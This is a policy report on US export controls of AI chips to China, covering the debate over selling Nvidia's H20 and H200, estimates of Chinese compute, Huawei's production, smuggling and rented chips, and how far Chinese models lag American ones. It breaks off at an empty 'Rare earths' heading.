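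A sliding scale keeps the gap between the two countries' chips roughly constant, while a fixed limit lets it grow with each new generation. The Trump administration largely returned to the sliding scale when it let Nvidia sell China the H200 but not its Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. The Congressional Research Service notes that as Nvidia moves on to its Rubin chips, the company may argue that China should be allowed to buy Blackwells too.

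### The case for withholding

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for chip controls before DeepSeek's models came close to American ones at low cost in January 2025, and he continued to afterwards, when many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls were pointless. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that a country with more chips will still get better AI as training methods improve. Results improve steadily with more compute. For example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods cut the cost of a given result, by his guess about fourfold a year, but developers spend the savings on larger models.

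Chips also limit how much a country can use its models once it has trained them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre running the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on drone manufacture. A rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

Amodei expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. That now looks too confident. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion of Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies used remotely. In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to restrict such remote access as well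 as chip sales.

Supporters of the controls also argue that there is no safe way to sell only to civilians. Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so the armed forces benefit directly from commercial breakthroughs. In July 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered a similar argument on CNN by saying that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Some Chinese officers may well think that way, but a military can use a model that a company trained on American chips without buying the chips itself. Huang's reply also weakens the case for making China dependent on American chips, since Chinese companies can see the same risk.

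Amodei's third argument is about safety. He told Schneider, host of the podcast *ChinaTalk*, that he still worries about racing, but that if the two countries are evenly matched, neither has much reason to hold back. A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to test its models and prepare defences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, argues that if powerful AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Even with a lead, the United States might not be cautious, because American companies also race each other. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

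Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out, it competes with Chinese open-source models. But many members of Congress without that interest agree with it. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a proposal to give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. The Senate included it in a defence bill, but the final version left it out. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the OVERWATCH bill, which Amodei supports. It would write key parts of the 2022 and 2023 rules into law so that a president could not easily trade them away.

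### The case for selling

Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform that developers have used since 2007. An engineer with years of CUDA code has to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's chips. Chinese engineers who keep using CUDA improve tools that American companies also use, but if they leave, they will build up a rival platform that Huawei can sell around the world.

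Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. At his confirmation hearing that January, he had instead suggested stronger export controls, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, argued in 2025 that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and revenue it could use to compete abroad.

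Amodei finds it absurd to sell China chips to make it dependent on them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison exaggerates what a single chip can do. His more practical objection is that China is, he thinks, several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and the most powerful AI will probably arrive before it catches up. If so, dependence would come too late to be useful.

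The case for selling also depends on the customer staying dependent, and Beijing plans to rely on its own chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese officials were letting in limited numbers of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent while domestic chips took most of the market. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In 2020 China's antitrust regulator had already required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which would soften a sudden cut-off. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

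Selling would weaken Huawei only if the imported chips replaced Huawei's. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese factories can make 800,000 AI chips a year. If Chinese companies want only 800,000 and import 300,000, local manufacturers lose up to 300,000 sales. If the companies want 2 million, local manufacturers still sell everything they make, and the imports add to China's compute. The second case seems closer to the truth. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered up to 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation chips in 2026, which suggests that they could not get enough chips elsewhere. This argument for selling could become stronger as Chinese production grows, because imports would hurt Huawei more in a glut.

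Sales to China also bring in money for American research, though Nvidia could have paid for all its research without them in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It received $17 billion from China that year, about 13 per cent of its revenue, and made a profit of about $73 billion after spending about $13 billion on research and development. Losing Chinese sales would matter more to a smaller chip company, or to Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

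Some people who favour selling chips would still restrict the machines that make them. The two policies complement each other because Huawei can compete with Nvidia only if factories can make enough of the chips it designs. Nvidia opposes the controls on its own products, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the company has benefited from US controls that keep Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC.

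### Why Washington blocked and then allowed the H20 and H200

In April 2025, officials began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS initially turned down Nvidia's application, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could not sell.

Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences for the H20. Sacks and Lutnick argued that the chip was too old to threaten the American lead and that selling it would help keep Chinese customers. Trump later called it "obsolete". Lutnick also said the decision was part of a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need and China had been withholding. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva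 and London.

Nvidia agreed to the government's 15 per cent share in August, though Trump said he had asked Huang for 20. Few H20s were sold on these terms, because Chinese regulators raised security concerns and discouraged companies from buying them. Chinese leaders had reportedly found Lutnick's remarks about addiction insulting.

The H200 decision in December followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. The argument that China was getting only inferior goods was harder to make this time, because the H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20 by the measure in the export rules. Officials reportedly reasoned that Huawei could already match the H200 by linking many of its own chips together. That may be true of one large system, but Huawei might still be unable to build enough of them.

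In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different justification, saying the sales would "strengthen national security". It argued that they would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers or help China make its own advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS did not discuss whether the H200 would fill gaps in China's computing power or support military uses of AI, which were the main concerns behind the original ban. Amodei called the sales "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

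The arrangement had almost stopped working by November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who briefly ran the company between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement that month, did not explain why.

### Security rules as bargaining chips and a source of revenue

Several former US officials object to trading security controls for commercial concessions, which earlier administrations refused to do. If Beijing learns that it can win access to chips by holding back magnets, it has a reason to do so again. Besides chips, the US concessions included suspending the rule on companies owned by Entity List members.

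The administration's defenders can reply that the magnets were a security problem too. A country that cannot make motors for its missiles without the magnets may be right to give up a small advantage in AI to get them back. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how long China keeps its side. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China was reportedly still slowing exports of the materials it had restricted.

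Revenue sharing is harder to defend as a security measure, because a chip is just as useful to China's military after Nvidia has paid a share of the price to the US Treasury. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned in 2025 that the arrangement would give the government an incentive to approve sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it made American security principles look negotiable for a fee. A 25 per cent share of the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's autumn quarter would have been about $600 million, which is trivial for the federal government, though a president could benefit politically from announcing it.

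No public evidence shows that the money changed a particular decision. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November 2026 senior Democrats on the tax committees of both houses began to investigate the revenue arrangement. The Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee asked Huang and Lutnick to testify in December. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming it wants to win the AI race.

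### Objections from China and the middle tier

China's government rejects the idea that the controls are a narrow security measure. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and a ban on chip sales. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the essay as proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The essay was a company executive's opinion, not US policy, but the underlying complaint is reasonable. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, noted that Amodei wants China to eventually cooperate on pacing AI while he openly tries to widen the American lead.

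Amodei replies that he wants to prevent China's government from gaining military dominance, not to keep its people from benefiting from AI in medicine and science. But because the same chips have both military and civilian uses, a policy strict enough to prevent military dominance will also leave Chinese hospitals and universities with less compute.

China has also complained about the quality of the chips it was allowed to buy. In September 2025 its antitrust regulator found that Nvidia had broken the terms of the 2020 agreement, and accused it of selling degraded products to China. American law had required Nvidia to sell weaker chips there, so the company could not easily satisfy both governments. Some analysts think China brought the case to get access to better chips.

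Countries in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule had a different grievance: they faced limits on chip imports although nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier, even though they all belong to a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

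The Megaspeed case offers some support for the rule. Former US officials argue that, if the rule had been in force, BIS would have had to look at who would use the chips before they went to Southeast Asia. But the rule also treated a NATO ally such as Poland much like a known transit point for smuggled chips, which was a serious drawback.

After the Trump administration dropped the rule, some countries negotiated their own terms. In November 2025 the administration approved chip exports to Humain and G42, companies backed by the Saudi and Emirati governments. Both governments reportedly promised to invest in the United States and to keep China away from the chips. Under a draft rule in February 2026, the largest orders could have required investment in American data centres or security guarantees, but BIS withdrew the draft the next month. Negotiating terms suits rich countries that can offer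 investments, but a poorer country might have done better with a fixed allowance.

### Does denial speed up the race?

Chinese leaders have good reason to spend more on catching up if they believe that Washington means to keep them permanently behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any agreement to slow AI if it would leave China permanently in second place. He suggests that the United States seek a deal that limits both countries by threatening to throttle trade. This would also use controls as a bargaining chip, but in exchange for restraint in AI rather than magnets or money.

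Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient, with a national chip plan that came four years before Washington began tightening its rules. American companies were selling freely at the time, and their exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew almost fivefold between 2014 and 2021. These sales do not seem to have reduced China's ambitions, and they helped equip its factories.

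The Chinese government wanted to make advanced chips at home before the export controls, which is good evidence that the controls did not create the country's chip programme. But they may have made China work harder at it. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company could buy the best chips in the world and had little commercial reason to help Huawei improve. Losing access to Nvidia gave private companies a reason to share what had mostly been a government goal. Wanting to make chips at home is also different from racing to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China has joined that race yet.

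Sullivan thinks the danger can be managed. He told Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. In November 2024, two years into the chip controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The controls therefore did not rule out all cooperation, though the agreement required neither side to give up anything it wanted.

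### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of the argument is about timing. Amodei forecast transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, which leaves about a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a later estimate at the same Davos meeting in January 2026 (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm*). Rhodium Group identifies a related dispute about "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human help. If the first country to achieve it gains a decisive lead, the next few years matter far more than later Chinese dependence. Dependence would have time to bring benefits if the effects are gradual, as Huang and his allies expect.

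People also disagree about how quickly Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers can grow. Huang said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chips, while Amodei puts the gap in production at several years. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. The looser one lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington stops H200 sales and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access.

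| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The stricter policy produces a larger American lead in every column. But if Huang is right that strict controls speed up Chinese chipmaking and looser ones slow it down, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with fast growth and looser controls with slow growth. The lead is fivefold in both cases. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, so the choice also depends on when AGI arrives.

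If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a country with one twelfth of the compute could match today's leading model in about 21 months, and one with a seventh in about 17. On this rough estimate, the stricter policy would put China another four to five months behind the United States in 2027. The real delay could be shorter, because Chinese firms will also add chips and can learn from American models. Whether a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving by then and what the leader does with the time.

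Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Amodei prefers a world in which the United States and its allies lead, because he fears what an autocratic government could do with powerful AI. Chinese officials see such a world as American domination. People can also disagree about how much harm to Chinese civilians is acceptable for American security, and whether a government should ever accept payment for relaxing a security rule. A Polish minister might accept every number in Rhodium's table and still object to Washington deciding how much compute Poland may have.

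## Have the controls slowed China, and what have they provoked?

Researchers can count China's chips and test its models, but they can only guess what the results would have been without export controls. The rules have also changed almost every year. Chinese developers could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023 and its H20 until April 2025, so most Chinese models released before 2026 are evidence about the effects of controls with large gaps. The main comparisons of Chinese and American models start in 2023, a few months after the first broad controls, so they provide no baseline from before the controls.

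Data about China are also incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

### How much compute does China have?

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same theoretical processing speed. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a US research group. Epoch AI added up the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought, leaving out smuggled ones. It also uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production to work out where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States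 and about 10 per cent to China.

Smuggling could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own factories at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. Adding the group's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises China's share to between 8 and 9 per cent. Given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the share could be anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent.

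China's official total is similar. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that it was 788 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second) in June 2025. That is the capacity of about 800,000 H100s.

The largest sites also differ greatly in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the 81,000 estimate on satellite images of the buildings, a model of how much power their cooling equipment can support, and company disclosures.

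China's share of compute has fallen, as one would expect if the controls were working, but it would probably have fallen somewhat without them because American companies have spent far more on data centres than anyone else. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch AI's estimate, and could not have matched American spending even in an open market. The chip shortage may be one reason they earn so little, since a company without spare compute cannot serve many more customers.

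### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to about 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is 6 per cent.

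The estimate for 2026 works backwards from the supply of memory, which Epoch AI considers the main limit on Huawei's production.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
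| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on how many chips Huawei expects to ship. About a third of those chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

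The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip, has about half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers and similar memory bandwidth. That puts Huawei roughly four years behind, since the H100 began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200. The number format probably explains part of the disagreement. The 950 is about as fast on 4-bit numbers as the H100 is on 8-bit ones, so developers whose models work at the lower precision get more out of Huawei's chip. Huawei also links 384 of its older chips into a single system, which makes up for their individual weakness but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

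Forecasters have underestimated Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, called an output of 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. CFR's conclusion that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia still holds, because even on its aggressive assumptions Huawei's compute would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

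SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese factories. It estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) each month in 2026, and that a third of this capacity would be enough for millions of Huawei processors. This estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's view that memory is the bottleneck, since a processor is of little use without memory.

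There is strong evidence that the controls have slowed China's chipmaking. Huawei lacks memory because of the December 2024 rule, and SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei's earlier products suggest that it would have used more foreign parts without the controls. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. According to the Congressional Research Service, China is reportedly pressing Washington to relax the memory controls, and it would be unlikely to use its bargaining power on a rule that did no harm.

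The shortage affects Chinese AI companies too. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Those 160,000 chips are half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

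From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and compares the dates at which each country's models reached a given score.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found a lag of about eight months. It used a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

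p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found DeepSeek V4 close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a chance of about 93 per cent.

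DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. But companies choose which benchmarks to publish, and models can do unusually well on public tests whose questions appeared in their training data. V4 scored 97 per cent on one public mathematics test, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

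The gap appears to have narrowed during 2026. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months since January 2026, though that compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3 per cent. A small percentage gap can understate the difference in ability, as on the mathematics test, where V4 was only three points behind because both models got almost everything right.

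The trend may not last. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, citing the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

None of these figures measures how much the controls have delayed China. A steady lag could mean that the controls make no difference, or that they hold China back while smuggling, rented chips and better training methods help it keep up. A six-month lag also covers twice as much improvement if AI progress doubles in speed.

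### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, it became the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a website's visitors see. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted that it outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. The newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

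Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills, where American companies may have made unusual progress.

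Kimi K3 shows that the controls have not stopped a Chinese company from coming close to the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had explained that this was possible because a country short of compute can still concentrate enough of it on a few important projects. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which about 4,100 H100s could do in a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Moonshot surely used more for K3, but even fifty times as much would occupy 100,000 H100s for only two months. China had about twelve times that many H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips.

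Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that China can do without American chips. Its developer, Moonshot, may have had about 20,000 Nvidia H200s through an agreement with Alibaba. If the White House is right that the company also used newer GB300s in Thailand, the model was partly a product of gaps in the controls.

One strong model also does not test the limits that RAND considered most important. Scarce compute restricts how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many people can use the results. Chinese companies have partly avoided the last limit by publishing their models' weights, which lets foreign users run the models on their own hardware. DW, the German broadcaster, links the Chinese preference for open, "good enough" models to the chip controls. RAND also expected the controls to matter more as training runs grow, because China might need 300,000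 of Huawei's 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of diversion, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods. The first starts with public allegations, mostly from indictments and journalists' investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's market by how much each sells.

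| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of all the compute in China. It depends heavily on the share of smuggling that the authorities and journalists discover. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is a quarter, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. At 10 per cent, the same evidence would imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80 per cent. Two cases also account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total, so a mistake about either one would matter.

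Other estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's resale method also draws on the think tank's, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems.

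Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the statistics may also differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its count almost certainly understates the problem.

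US prosecutors brought their largest case against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. They allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. A plea deal in a smaller case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, also pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling its software to a Chinese military university and paid about $213 million in penalties.

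In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, reportedly identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the networks of China Telecom, a state-owned company. The United States does not allow exports of the B300 to China. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model, and the discovery is little help in estimating how many restricted chips are in China. But it suggests that they reach state companies as well as private ones. Chinese law does not forbid selling such chips inside China, so American investigators have to catch them before they arrive.

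In August BIS reportedly opened an investigation into how Chinese firms obtain Nvidia's chips overseas. In November it added seven organisations to the Entity List, some with ties to Alibaba or to Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. Better enforcement may reduce smuggling, but it will also uncover more old cases, so the number of known violations could rise while smuggling falls.

### Rented chips

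Renting chips is harder to measure because the chips never enter China and cloud companies seldom name their customers. Epoch AI excludes rentals from its smuggling estimate because most were legal before the November 2026 rule.

Megaspeed, the largest known supplier, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion of chips. That would be roughly 420,000 to 490,000 H100-equivalents, based on the rates implied by Epoch AI's two biggest smuggling cases (about 56,000 and 65,000 per billion dollars). Chinese companies may not have used all of these chips, and some may also be counted in the smuggling estimate. Still, renting from this one supplier could have given Chinese companies nearly as much compute as all the smuggling up to 2025.

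Nvidia's actions suggest that the practice was common. In November 2026 it reportedly told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers from outside China in future contracts. It would have had no reason to do this unless some cloud companies were selling mostly to Chinese firms.

### Costs to American companies and effects on Chinese innovation

Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue was still 50 per cent higher than a year earlier.

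*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the broadest study of American suppliers. It compares US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies whose customers did not. Around the announcements, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank lending and employment also fell, and the economists found no evidence that they made up for these losses with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. The study covers controls on many industries. The fall in share prices measures the losses investors expected, which may differ from the eventual losses.

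Forecasts of disaster for the US chip industry have not come true so far. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group warned that a complete ban on selling chips to Chinese customers could cost US chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue. Washington never imposed a complete ban, and demand for AI chips elsewhere grew enormously. That growth can hide lost sales in China. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, much of which might have gone to Nvidia in an open market.

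Evidence about Chinese innovation is less direct. In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) used patent citations to measure how much each country's inventors relied on the other's work during the first two decades of this century. As a field decoupled, Chinese firms in it obtained more patents but became less productive and less valuable. One possible explanation is that companies that lose access to foreign technology spend more on research, but some of that research duplicates what already exists. However, most of the data predate the AI chip controls, and decoupling had causes besides American policy.

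After China limited exports of rare earths around 2010, industries elsewhere that depended on them innovated and exported more, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. They combined patent data with a measure of how much each industry relied on rare earths. If the same happens with chips, American controls will make Chinese engineers better at developing replacements for the missing parts. Huawei's large linked systems and its plan to stack layers of transistors look like examples. Such innovation can still leave China behind. Epoch AI estimates that stacking will not reach Huawei's AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia expects to have it in 2028.

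### China's support for its own chipmakers

China's chip programme is older than the American controls, but the controls may have enlarged it. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in its third in 2024. The second round came a few months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, and the third came after the first two sets of AI chip controls. But the fund might have grown anyway, as Chinese industrial programmes often do.

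One measure looks more like a direct response to the controls. Companies that build or expand chip factories in China must now buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This forces factories to accept worse machines, which would have had little obvious benefit in an open market, but it now serves as insurance against the United States cutting off the better ones. The rule also guarantees sales for Chinese equipment makers, which China's industrial planners might have wanted even without the controls.

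Private investment has followed, including a reported $8.6 billion that ChangXin Memory Technologies, the Chinese memory maker Huawei depends on most, raised when it listed in Shanghai in July 2026. The controls had removed much of ChangXin's foreign competition, which gave investors good reason to expect demand for its chips.

### Why Beijing holds back American chips

Beijing decides, through an approval process, which companies may buy imported AI chips and how many. IFP, a US think tank, notes that regulators barred purchases of Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. The roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have more than two thirds of the combined processing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year.

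Beijing has kept out chips that a government desperate for compute would have let in. It may want to protect Huawei's sales or to press Washington for better chips, and the Congressional Research Service sees signs of both. Part of China's current shortage is its own choice, so attributing the whole gap in compute to American controls overstates what they achieve.

Beijing would have little reason for the approval process without the controls. It began rejecting chips after Washington showed it could cut off the supply and American officials talked about making China dependent. China's preference for domestic technology predates the controls, but they gave Chinese officials a stronger argument for it.

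### Rare earths

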